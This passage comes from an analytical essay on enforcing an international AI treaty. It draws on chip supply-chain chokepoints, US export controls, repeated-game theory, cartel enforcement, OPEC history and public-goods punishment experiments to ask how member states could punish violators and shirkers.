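| Design | American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority | United States | Only against a buyer with no capable designers of its own |
| Fabrication | TSMC makes almost all, in a couple of plants | Taiwan | Nearly, for the most advanced chips |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML is the only maker | Netherlands | Yes, for new machines |
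| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate | South Korea and United States | No |

The Netherlands has the most control over a single stage of the chip supply chain, but withholding its machines would take effect slowly, because factories can go on making chips with the machines they already own. Taiwan could cut off new chips much sooner. Memory is a weakest-link problem involving only two states. If South Korea stopped its two firms from selling, the American firm Micron could still supply the violator until the United States acted too.

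Chokepoints reduce the number of states that have to cooperate, sometimes to one, but they do not make that state willing to act, as Olson's condition requires. Suppose that D alone controls an indispensable stage and could stop the violator by closing it. If closing it cost D 6 units, D would act, because it values the result at 10. But D's firms may earn a great deal from selling to the violator. If closing the stage cost D 12 units, it would keep selling, even though the group would gain 88 from its refusal. A, which has 40 units at stake, would then have good reason to pressure D or compensate it for its losses.

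### Export controls since 2022

American controls on chip sales to China are the closest thing to a test, though an imperfect one, because China had broken no treaty and the United States had its own rivalry with China in mind. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The government with the largest stake acted first and alone, as Olson's condition would suggest.

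Dutch and Japanese firms also make essential chipmaking equipment, so American restrictions alone could not cut off the supply. In 2023, after pressure from Washington, both governments introduced licensing rules for advanced equipment. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and applied them to foreign products that depend on American technology, so the rules covered Korean manufacturers whether or not Seoul agreed. Washington acted more like Snidal's coercive hegemon than like one of several chip states that each saw its own interest in acting. It had to assemble the coalition, though the small number of suppliers probably made that easier.

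The United States had led the controls but then loosened them. In December 2025, Babic and Wong report, President Trump announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China in return for a 25 per cent fee on all sales. Critics, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, accused him of selling out national security. How much this helps Chinese developers depends on how many of the chips reach them, which was not clear from the announcement. Either way, the US government now loses revenue each time it refuses a sale. In the invented example, A gains only 2 units by punishing. If selling to the violator earned A a fee of 3, punishing would leave it 1 unit worse off than selling. A would then stop, and the violator would go unpunished because no other state was punishing it.

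The decision looks different to anyone who thinks the controls were a mistake. Babic and Wong argue that the case for them leaves out the cheaper electronics that trade brings to American households and the leverage the United States gains when other countries depend on its technology. On that view, the American government had revised its estimate of what the controls were worth. But a treaty's other members lose the same punishment whether their leading punisher has shirked or changed its mind.

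China's own chips weaken the controls too. Huawei designs AI processors that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes without extreme ultraviolet machines. MIRI says China is trying to replicate every stage of the supply chain but making slow progress because modern chips are so complex. Babic and Wong are sceptical of the controls, but they quote Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as saying that the controls have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking capability. Both claims are plausible, but nobody can observe what China would have made without the controls. The controls also gave Chinese firms a strong reason to buy domestic chips.

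The controls might lose their effect even without a Chinese chip industry or a change of policy in Washington. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models what happens after someone demonstrates a dangerous AI capability. Reproducing it becomes cheaper as hardware improves, algorithms need less computing power and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, and enforcers may eventually have more of them to watch than they can sustain. Export controls therefore provide only a limited period of time. Sytsma recommends extending that period with forms of enforcement whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows, and using it to guard whatever else a person needs to turn the capability into a harm.

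MIRI accepts that better algorithms could in principle cancel out a coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a state with few chips many years. It adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a state that cannot replace them falls further behind. Neither MIRI nor Sytsma provides measurements. MIRI is arguing for its own proposal, and Sytsma's framework is a stylised model that shows how controls could decay but not how fast.

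Even a modest decay can stop punishment in a privileged group. Suppose that each punisher's effect on the violator starts at 0.2 and shrinks by a tenth every year. After three years it is about 0.146. A then gains 5.8 from punishing but loses 6, so it stops. Nobody now punishes, although the group would still gain more than 14 from each punishment.

### When the violator makes chips

MIRI is most confident that an outside country would find it virtually impossible to produce the best AI hardware if China, the United States and their close allies were all in the coalition. This has little bearing on a breach by a member, and the states most able to build a dangerous system are the ones MIRI most wants as members.

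Other members cannot cut a violator off from a stage that it holds itself. If the violator were the United States, they could not deny it American designs or Micron's memory. They would have to rely mainly on Taiwan's factories and Dutch machines, and both governments depend on American military support. If it were China, other states would still hold every stage in the table, and closing one would do more damage if they acted before Chinese substitutes improved. A violator such as South Korea or the Netherlands would be in a weaker position, because holding one stage is of little use without access to the others.

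A chip-producing violator can also cut the punishers off from its own stage of chip production, which raises the cost of punishing. In the invented example, A punishes only while its cost stays below 8, so retaliation that added 3 units to that cost would stop it. B and C could still act together, but only if each cared more about stopping the violator than in the example, where a cost of 9 exceeds the gain of 8 from their two punishments.

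The remaining difficulty is that a violator may already have enough chips to train a dangerous model. Those chips would last for several years, well beyond the end of the training run. Closing a stage of the chip supply chain could keep the state from building a larger system later, but it would not stop a run already under way.

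## Writing a punishment strategy that states will carry out

A state that could close a chokepoint may still prefer to leave punishment to others. In the invented example, shirking on a single breach saves B and C 2 units each and D and E 4 each. But states deal with one another for decades, and a state may do better to punish if shirking now would lose it something it wants later. Other members must then be willing to impose that loss, which again raises the question of who punishes the shirkers.

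### How future losses deter shirking

At a discount factor δ of 0.9, one unit is worth 0.9 today if it arrives next year and 0.81 if it arrives the year after. Suppose treaty members enjoy some benefit that they can withhold from one another, such as easier access to chips, worth L a year to each. They notice a shirker with probability p, and then exclude it from the benefit for T years, starting next year. A state that saves g by shirking does better to punish when

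g < p × L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

For the five members, let L be 3 and p be one half. The table shows what a shirker can expect to lose.

| Length of exclusion | Expected loss at δ = 0.9 | Expected loss at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| 2 years | 2.57 | 1.13 |
| 3 years | 3.66 | 1.31 |
| 4 years | 4.64 | 1.41 |
| Permanent | 13.50 | 1.50 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, two years of exclusion deter B and C from shirking, which would save them 2 each, and four years deter D and E, which would save 4 each. The states that care least about the violator need the longest exclusion because they save the most by shirking. With a discount factor of 0.5, even permanent exclusion deters nobody. The losses would double if every shirker were noticed. They would also double if exclusion started at once, which is one attraction of deposits that members pay in advance. With either change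 alone, two years would deter B and C, but no length of exclusion would deter D and E.

Some states may punish a breach even if nobody threatens them for failing to do so. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, argues that a state deciding whether to punish considers the long-term value of the rule as well as the current breach, because violations may spread until cooperation breaks down. B loses 2 by punishing, so it would punish without a threat if this protected future benefits worth more than 2 to it. The argument probably applies more to large states than to small ones, because preserving a rule is also a public good, and D can hope that A will do it.

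### Punishing the state that fails to punish

Game theorists study threats of this kind with the folk theorem, which concerns players who face the same situation again and again. An outcome is an equilibrium if no player gains by departing from it alone. A player's reservation value is the least that the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can, and no equilibrium can give it less than this (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994, *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*). According to the theorem, if players are patient enough, almost any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its reservation value can be an equilibrium.

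In the simplest proof, if a player departs from the strategy, the others hold it to its reservation value forever. The threat deters, but carrying it out may hurt the punishers so much that they would rather not. Game theorists therefore look for a "perfect" equilibrium, in which every player still wants to follow the strategy after somebody has broken it. This is the second-order problem in another form, because a strategy fails the requirement whenever some punisher would do better by shirking.

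One early answer was to add a penalty for each new level of shirker. This works if players do not discount the future, but Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that it can fail if they do. In their example, punishing hurts the punisher more than the target, so each threatened loss must be larger than the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every punisher loses twice what it inflicts. The threats must then grow from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 1 unit a year for ever, starting next year, is equivalent to losing 9 today. If the members can inflict no more than 1 unit a year, they cannot carry out the fifth threat, which requires a loss of 16.

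Fudenberg and Maskin's own strategy has no such ladder because it punishes every departure under the same rule. If a player departs from the agreed behaviour, the others hold it to its reservation value for long enough to cancel its gain. Afterwards, every player except the offender receives a small permanent bonus. If anyone departs during the punishment or later, the punishment starts again with that player as its target. A state that fails to punish is therefore punished next. A patient enough player will accept the temporary losses from punishing to get the permanent bonus.

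*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu 1988) shows that every perfect equilibrium outcome can be supported by one plan for normal times and one punishment for each player, which applies whatever that player did wrong. A treaty with five members would therefore need six plans. If a player resists its own punishment, the others may only have to restart it. The same punishments apply to a player that fails to punish another, and to one that fails to punish that failure, so the strategy doesn't need an endless series of higher-order punishments. Abreu uses the term "optimal penal code" for the set of harshest punishments that players would carry out.

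In the example, suppose B has shirked and the others must exclude it for two years, which costs C 1 unit a year. C would save at most 1.9 by continuing to trade with B, but it would then be the next state to face exclusion, with an expected loss of 2.57, so it excludes B. If excluding B cost C 2 units a year, C would save 3.8 by trading, so it would keep trading. Longer exclusions would not change this, because they would raise the cost of excluding B in the same proportion as the threatened loss. A permanent bonus of a third of a unit a year for states that did their part would be enough to make C exclude B, and the members might pay for it out of B's forfeited benefits.

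The strategy also requires that members can reward and punish states individually. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example with three players who always receive the same payoff. Nobody can hurt one of them without hurting all three, so the folk theorem fails. A treaty whose only benefit is safety from a dangerous AI system comes close to this, since members cannot withhold that safety from a state that shirks. They therefore need to provide some other benefit that they can withhold from individual states.

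Two further assumptions would worry a treaty designer. Fudenberg and Maskin assume that if several players depart at once, the others ignore it. The theorem therefore gives no protection if B and C agree to shirk together, as states with a common trading partner might well do. Fudenberg and Maskin also assume that players see exactly what everyone did. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) relaxes this assumption, but its main condition is that players can use the public evidence to distinguish one player's departure from another's. Members that sometimes accuse the wrong state, a familiar problem in cartels, may not meet this condition.

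### When one year may decide the outcome

The discount factor also reflects the chance that the benefit will still exist next year. A government that would otherwise use a factor of 0.9, but thinks there is a 45 per cent chance each year that events will make the treaty worthless, should use about 0.5. That puts it in the last column of the table, where exclusion deters nobody. Permanent exclusion stops deterring D and E if they think that yearly chance is above about 19 per cent, and B and C if they think it is above about 37 per cent.

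An AI breach could easily lead members to put little weight on the future. A member that thinks the violator's training run will settle within a year who dominates the technology may care little about access to the coalition's chips in later years. Cooperation can break down once players discount the future beyond a definite threshold. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma described by Fudenberg and Maskin, players with a discount factor below one half never cooperate, but permanent cooperation becomes possible at exactly one half.

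A known final year would be worse, because nobody can threaten to punish a state after it. A member that gains by shirking will therefore shirk in that year, whatever it did before. Since its cooperation in the last year is already lost, the threat of losing it can't deter shirking the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. This argument depends on everyone being certain about the end date and about each other's motives. Fudenberg and Maskin show that cooperation can return if there is even a small chance that a player will keep the bargain for as long as everyone else does. But their result requires many rounds, and a race lasting a year or two has too few.

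High stakes also give members a direct reason to punish, so a member that sees the breach as a threat to its survival may need no persuading. A member that expects upheaval whichever side wins is harder to persuade, because it has little reason to stop the violator and little to lose from exclusion.

### The temptation to forgive

A simpler threat than Abreu's is to abandon joint punishment permanently if any state shirks. Every state would then do what is best for itself in a single encounter, so in the example A would punish alone. The threat is credible because no state would then gain by acting differently. It also deters shirking if breaches happen every year. With a discount factor of 0.9, D would save 4 by shirking but face an expected loss of 9.

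Carrying out the punishment would cut the group's yearly gain from 70 to 14. Once D had shirked, all five members would do better to overlook it and start again, and D would know this beforehand. Dropping an agreed punishment because everyone gains by forgiving is called renegotiation. It differs from free riding in that each punisher may be willing to do its share, but the punishers as a group would rather not punish.

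In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) models what happens if states only sign treaties whose punishments would survive renegotiation. Each of N identical countries either cooperates or defects. If z countries cooperate, each defector gets bz and each cooperator gets dz − c, where c is the cost of cooperating. Barrett assumes that c is greater than d and that d is at least as large as b, so defecting is always the better choice in a single round, even though all the countries do best if everyone cooperates.

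The countries follow a strategy named Getting-Even, under which a country cooperates unless it has defected less often than some other country. If one country defects for a round, the rest defect in the next round while the offender cooperates alone, and then everyone cooperates again. During the punishment each punisher gets b. By forgiving, each would get dN − c. They therefore carry out the punishment only if b is at least dN − c, or

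N ≤ (b + c)/d.

If b and d are 3 and c is 4, at most two countries can sustain full cooperation. Two countries would get 2 each by cooperating, but a country gets 3 by punishing, so it punishes. Three countries would get 5 each by cooperating, which is more than the 3 from punishing, so they forgive, and the threat of punishment deters nobody. If instead b and d are 1 and c is 149, as many as 150 countries can cooperate, but each gains only 1. With the first set of values, 150 cooperating countries would have gained 446 each. Large numbers of countries can therefore sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it.

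### Barrett's claim that staying out is the real problem

Barrett thinks that both the managerial school and its critics overlooked the states that never sign. He illustrates the problem by assuming that signatories always comply. With five countries and the same payoffs as before (3z for a defector and 3z − 4 for a cooperator), if two countries sign, they get 2 each and the three outsiders get 6 each. An outsider that joined would get 5 instead of 6, so none does, although all five would get 11 each if they all signed.

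Perfect compliance therefore does not produce full cooperation. Barrett concludes that the constraint on cooperation is "free-rider deterrence, not compliance enforcement". In the model, the worst a member can do to the others is act as if it had left the treaty, so a threat strong enough to keep states from leaving will also keep them from cheating. This argument is less convincing for an AI treaty, whose members might receive chips and technical information that outsiders do not. A member that cheats in secret could then do more damage than a state that never joined.

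Barrett's limit also depends on the assumption that countries can punish only by ceasing to provide the public good themselves. Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, list further assumptions, including that every country sees at once and without error what the others did, and that punishment begins immediately and at full force. Real treaties have other penalties. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol deters free riding with trade sanctions against non-members, and a sanction that does the punishers little harm gives them less reason to forgive.

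Later models avoid the limit by having only some of the members punish. With three countries and the payoffs above, suppose one country punishes an offender while the third keeps cooperating. The punisher gets 6, more than the 5 it would get by forgiving. The offender gets 2 instead of 5 that year, a loss of 3 that outweighs the 1 it gained by defecting. In *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, Asheim and Holtsmark (2009) show that a fully efficient agreement can survive renegotiation in this weaker sense if the discount factor is high enough. In their view, states need not choose between a deep treaty with few members and a shallow one with many.

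Barrett considered and rejected this kind of punishment, because the third country gets only 2 while the punishment lasts and would rather forgive. The disagreement is over whether forgiveness needs the punisher's consent. If it does, the punisher can refuse and the punishment stands. But the punisher and the third country together get 8 by punishing and 10 by forgiving, so the third country could pay the punisher to forgive the offender. States make side payments often enough that this is a real risk, though such deals take time to arrange, and a short punishment leaves little to bargain about.

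Experimental evidence counts against Barrett's model as a description of how people behave. Helland and Hovi designed a laboratory game that closely matched the model's assumptions and tested two of its stranger predictions, that cooperation rises with the cost of contributing and that the number of cooperators does not depend on group size. They found "very little support" for either. Laboratory subjects may behave very differently from governments, and Helland and Hovi acknowledge that no experiment can reproduce international politics. Even so, it is safer to use Barrett's formula as a warning about punishments that also hurt the states imposing them than as a forecast of how many states will sign.

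### Why a long future also delays agreement

So far a longer future has only helped, but members must agree on terms before they can enforce them. In the example, five punishments cost 30 units in all. If each state pays for its own punishment, A and D each pay 6. Under Olson's proportional split, A pays 12 and D pays 3. Both states are better off under either arrangement than when A punishes alone, but A will prefer to pay 6 and D will prefer to pay 3.

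Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models this in two stages. Two states first hold out for the better of two possible deals until one of them gives in. They then enforce the deal in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let x − y be the difference between the two deals, r the rate at which the states discount each year, and c₁ and c₂ what each loses per year without a deal. If neither gives in at once, the expected delay is

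(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

With a difference of 1 and losses of 5 each, the delay averages one year at a discount rate of 10 per cent and two years at 5 per cent. Patient states hold out longer because the better terms benefit them for more years and because they lose less by waiting.

Trade negotiations fit this pattern. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the decisive concessions came only when the American government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that both sides bargained hard because they expected the result to bind them. States have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable. Quick agreement on a treaty's punishment clause may therefore mean that the members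 do not expect to use it.

The result is weaker than the formula suggests. Fearon allows only two deals, but states can usually propose compromises, and he concedes that theory gives no clear answer about delay when they can. Governments are also slow for other reasons, such as technical complexity and domestic politics. The tension still matters for AI. A government that fears a decisive breach within a year or two has good reason to settle quickly, but the threat of later exclusion is weak in the same circumstances.

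### Knowing which equilibrium the states are in

The folk theorem's main weakness is that it allows too many outcomes. Rasmusen (1992) describes it as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes. Barrett makes the same complaint, since always defecting is an equilibrium too. In one equilibrium of the example, all five members punish violators and exclude shirkers. In another, A punishes alone every time, because B and the others will shirk if they expect nobody to exclude them for it.

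Which of these occurs depends on what the members expect of each other. With two years of exclusion and a discount factor of 0.9, B should punish only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that the others would carry out an exclusion. D, which faces four years, needs to be at least 86 per cent sure. Permanent exclusion would lower these figures to about 15 and 30 per cent. But if exclusion also harms the states that impose it, making it longer gives them more reason to forgive.

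Barrett expects negotiators to avoid the bad equilibria, because diplomats who meet face to face would not knowingly choose an outcome that is worse for everyone. This is reasonable for the equilibrium in which nobody cooperates, but it helps less in choosing among the better ones, where the states in Fearon's model would each hold out for the terms they prefer. A written treaty can narrow the choice by naming who must act, what they must do and what happens to a member that does not. Members will still judge the treaty by how the last violation was handled. If they let B go unpunished once, D has reason to drop below 86 per cent, and a member that expects D to shirk has less reason to punish the next violator itself.

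## What cartels show about catching and answering cheats

Price-fixing firms also have to deal with cheats without a court's help. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to charge more, or produce less, than they would separately. Such agreements are now illegal in the United States and the European Union, and the international cartels that once operated legally usually had no court to enforce their contracts. Each member gains from the others' restraint, and would gain more by quietly selling extra at the high price. If the others respond with a price war, they lose profits along with the cheat, much as a treaty member loses trade when it punishes a violator. Prosecutors have opened the files of many cartels, so researchers can see how the members handled cheating.

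### Why a cartel of everyone may not last

A firm that dislikes its quota can simply leave. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, model an industry of identical firms in which the cartel sets the price and the outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. Let M(k) be each member's profit when k firms belong to the cartel, and O(k) each outsider's. The cartel is internally stable if no member gains by leaving,

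O(k − 1) ≤ M(k),

and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining,

M(k + 1) ≤ O(k).

Firms outside a cartel always earn more than its members, because they sell at the cartel's high price without cutting their output. In one example, n firms face a total demand of n(1 − p) at price p, and making q units costs a firm q²/2. The table shows the profits for five firms, multiplied by 1,000.

| Firms in the cartel | Price | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
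|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – | 125 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 130 | 136 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 137 | 151 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 149 | 177 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 167 | – |

Only the cartel of three is stable. A member that left it would earn 136 instead of 137, and an outsider that joined would earn 149 instead of 151. Each member earns 12 more than under open competition, but would earn 42 more in a cartel of all five. With these demand and cost curves, three remains the only stable size however many more firms the industry has, so in a large industry the cartel hardly affects the price. Similarly, in Barrett's model of treaties, many countries cooperate fully only when they gain little by it.

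When a firm leaves the cartel of three, the remaining two choose whatever price now suits them best, and that lower price makes leaving unprofitable. Second-order free riding doesn't arise, because neither of them gives anything up to punish the firm that left.

These conditions assume that a departing firm expects nobody to follow it. A member of the five-firm cartel would then leave, since it would earn 177 instead of 167. But the remaining four-firm cartel is also unstable, and once a second firm leaves, the first earns only 151. A firm that foresees this will stay. A large treaty may therefore last longer than these conditions suggest if its members believe that one exit would lead to others.

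### Telling cheating from bad luck

A cartel member profits more from cheating secretly than from leaving, because the other members keep to the agreement. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treats it as an axiom that "all agreements whose violation would be profitable to the violator must be enforced". He argues that enforcement consists mostly of detecting cheating, because rivals match a price cut once they know about it, and the cheat then loses its advantage.

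Suppose each secret price cut has a probability p of reaching a rival's ears. If a firm offers the cut to n customers, the probability that a rival hears of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1 per cent, this comes to 63 per cent for 100 customers and 99.996 per cent for 1,000. A sensible cheat therefore approaches a few large buyers. The same reasoning applies to sanctions. If every illicit shipment carries the same risk of exposure, the other members are much more likely to catch a member that sends hundreds of small shipments than one that sends a single large one.

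Firms that don't hear about a rival's price cut can still notice that they are losing customers, but customers also leave for other reasons. In one of Stigler's calculations, a firm suspects a price cut only when its loss of old customers is at least one standard deviation above normal. With two sellers and 20 buyers who return to their usual seller 95 per cent of the time, a cheat can raise its sales by 6.9 per cent without arousing suspicion. With 400 buyers it can gain only 1.5 per cent, because chance variation is proportionally smaller in a larger group. With 20 buyers who return only 80 per cent of the time, it can gain 12.6 per cent.

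*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares detecting cheats to a game of dice. A player who loses 20 of 50 rounds, when chance would suggest about 15, may only be unlucky, but the same rate of loss over 1,000 rounds points to an unfair die. If the die is unfair, the player keeps losing too often while waiting for more rounds. Members of an AI treaty might have only one suspicious training run to judge. They would then need direct evidence, because they could not rely on averages.

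### Punishing when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how a cartel can survive even if its members never find out who cheated. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output. A low price may mean that a firm has overproduced or that demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before they restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely, and the cartel holds if these two effects balance at the agreed output.

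In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it, yet weak demand still sets off occasional price wars. The firms fight them because if they ignored a low price, each would have a reason to overproduce next time. They need no extra incentive to take part, because a firm that expects the others to compete does best by competing too, rather than leaving the price war to them. In an example that Green and Porter base roughly on American railways of the 1880s, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

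The invented group of five treaty members could use the same strategy. Suppose breaches occur every year, and the members can see how much pressure the violator is under but not who is applying it. When the pressure looks too low, they suspend joint punishment for a fixed number of years, during which A punishes alone. If one member shirks, the yearly chance of a suspension rises to one half. D and E each save 4 units by shirking and lose 2 in each year of suspension. The discount factor is 0.9, as before.

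| Yearly chance of suspension when nobody shirks | Shortest suspension that deters D and E | Share of years lost although nobody shirks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 years | None |
| 5 per cent | 10 years | One third |
| 10 per cent | No length is enough | – |

False alarms do harm directly and also weaken the threat, because a member that expects joint punishment to stop soon anyway has less to lose by shirking. Most of the damage comes from punishing everybody at once. Green and Porter assume this is the only option, because a low market price hurts every seller. If treaty members could identify D, they could exclude D alone.

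### When cheating pays most

The temptation to cheat also changes over time. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) argues that it is often greatest when demand is high, because undercutting the others then brings a larger immediate gain. The cartel therefore charges less in good times to make cheating less attractive. The paper finds this consistent with the behaviour of American railways in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices. Green and Porter use the same railways to support a different explanation of price wars, so the railway evidence can't settle which is right.

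Wider evidence on how booms affect cartels is mixed. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, report that some comparisons across many cartels link fast-growing or unstable demand to shorter cartel lives. But in most of the individual cases they reviewed, the business cycle made little visible difference.

A violator can create such a temptation deliberately. If it offers D a single contract worth 6, D gains 10 by shirking, more than even the expected loss of 9 from the threat to end joint punishment permanently. The other members could do what Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel does and ask less of D for a while, for instance by letting it keep some harmless trade. Temporarily loosening a cap on AI training would be a poor way to protect it, because members would be most tempted to break the cap when a breakthrough seemed close, and loosening it then would allow the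 training run it was meant to prevent. Inspecting members more closely at such times would be safer.

### How real cartels dealt with cheats

Cartels last longer than the incentive to cheat might suggest. In the comparative studies that Levenstein and Suslow survey, average lifetimes range from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapse within a year, but some last for decades. Cheating ended some cartels, but new competitors and disputes over terms did so more often.

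The more detailed evidence comes from 81 international cartels that American or European authorities convicted after 1990. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that these cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Antitrust action ended almost 80 per cent of them, and cheating was the main cause of collapse in only six. The sample probably overstates how long cartels last, since prosecutors may never notice the shortest-lived ones. Competition from outsiders could end a cartel quickly. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the cartel gave up. New suppliers outside a coalition could undermine sanctions on an AI violator in the same way.

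Most members tried hard to avoid having to punish anyone. Four fifths of the cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices. Makers of insulated pipes had their auditors certify each year's sales, and European cartonboard producers sent regular reports to Fides, a company in Zurich, which returned only the totals. A third of the cartels also had compensation rules. A vitamin A producer that finished the year well above its quota had to buy vitamins from those that had fallen short. This removed much of the profit from overselling without requiring the members to agree on whether the producer had cheated or been lucky.

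Nearly all the cartels threatened retaliation, but only 19 per cent carried it out. They tolerated small violations or punished them lightly, which most theoretical models can't explain. Cartels with compensation rules were less likely to break up. Those that retaliated were more likely to, but this doesn't prove that retaliation destroys cartels, because members that are already quarrelling have more occasion to retaliate. When the pipe maker Løgstør rejected terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader, prices in major markets fell by 20 per cent. The dispute was over the terms of the agreement, and the cartel survived it.

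Compensation also suits treaty members because the group as a whole loses nothing and the other members have a reason to collect the payment. If they notice half of all shirking, a payment of slightly more than 8 units removes D's expected gain of 4. By comparison, the five states would lose a total of 56 units if they suspended joint punishment for a year. D might refuse to pay, so the members still need a harsher penalty in reserve. But everyone can see a refusal, while shirking is easy to hide, so members who kept the harsher penalty for refusals would be less likely to use it on an innocent state.

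### Saudi Arabia's change of course

Levenstein and Suslow leave the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) out of their survey because governments want more from a cartel than profit. For the same reason, OPEC is a closer parallel to a treaty. In the early 1980s demand for its oil fell, and several members sold more than their quotas. Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, supported the price by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to an average of about 3.4 million in 1985, with a low of under 2.5 million that summer. The smaller producers benefited from the higher price while Saudi Arabia lost most of its sales.

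Late in 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped doing this. It won back customers with contracts that tied the price of its crude oil to what refiners earned from their products, and in 1986 its output averaged about 4.9 million barrels a day. The price of American crude fell from about $30 a barrel in November 1985 to less than $12 the following July. In December 1986 OPEC's members agreed on new cuts and a target price of $18.

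The change did what a punishment would do, but Saudi Arabia may have just been tired of making up for the other members' overproduction and wanted its customers back. These motives are hard to separate, and the threat was more credible because both favored the change. Saudi Arabia sold more oil at about half the price and earned less than before. The low price also hurt the other OPEC members, whether or not they had kept to their quotas, and outside producers such as Britain and Norway. State A in the invented example would find it harder to discipline shirkers this way, because the violator would benefit most if A stopped punishing in protest.

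### Where an AI treaty differs from a cartel

The cartels' methods would work fairly well against shirking, because a state that shirks usually gains some trade, which the others can measure and make it pay for. Members could exchange customs figures every month, have an independent auditor check them, correct small lapses at little expense, and demand compensation before suspending anything. If they found a shirker a few months late, they would lose money, but the treaty would probably survive.

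An AI treaty might also make staying outside less attractive. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that make military AI systems easy to tell from civilian ones. Companies would join to sell to governments and to avoid exclusion from valuable markets. Outsiders would lose customers, whereas outsiders to a price cartel benefit from its high prices. The standards would make some violations easier to see, but they would not alone limit how powerful a system could be.

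The comparison with cartels is weakest for a breach of the treaty's main rule. A price-cutter gains until its rivals match the price, and after that the cartel can recover. A state that secretly trains a much more capable AI system might escape punishment permanently. In the earlier example, the violator gains 35 units from the breach and loses 190 from permanent sanctions. If it thinks it has a probability r of escaping the sanctions, its expected loss is 190 × (1 − r), which is less than 35 once r exceeds about 82 per cent. The true threshold would be lower, because such a system would also be worth far more than 35.

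Analysts disagree about whether any lead would be that decisive. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people) would not let a state reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or block all its missiles. If he is right, nuclear-armed punishers would keep some power over a violator that no longer feared trade sanctions. But Karl Mueller points out in another essay that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, whether or not it is true. A government that wrongly expects a decisive lead is as hard to deter with later penalties as one that expects it correctly.

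## Choosing between punishment by members and by a common body

Cartel members sometimes had an outside company collect their figures, but they retaliated against cheats themselves. Treaty members could also leave some of the punishing to a common body. In peer punishment, each member decides whether to punish, usually after a breach, and bears the cost of doing so. In pool punishment, members pay in advance for a body that punishes on everyone's behalf, as taxpayers pay for a police force. Peer punishment costs nothing while everyone keeps the rule, whereas a pool costs the same whether or not anyone breaks it. Researchers have compared the two in laboratory games played for money and in computer simulations.

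### Why people punish at their own expense

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a joint project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the player who gave it. In half the rounds, players then saw what the others had given and could pay to reduce another player's income. Reducing it by 10 per cent cost 1 token, and reducing it to zero cost 30.

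If players cared only about money, none would punish, so none would have reason to fear punishment or to contribute. The table shows how much players contributed on average, out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | All ten rounds, no punishment | All ten rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

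Players punished a free rider more heavily the further its contribution fell below the average of the others. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger, which made the threat credible even though punishing brought no material benefit. But punishment cost both the punisher and the punished money. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc point out in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) that average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment than in those without it.

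### Retaliation against punishers

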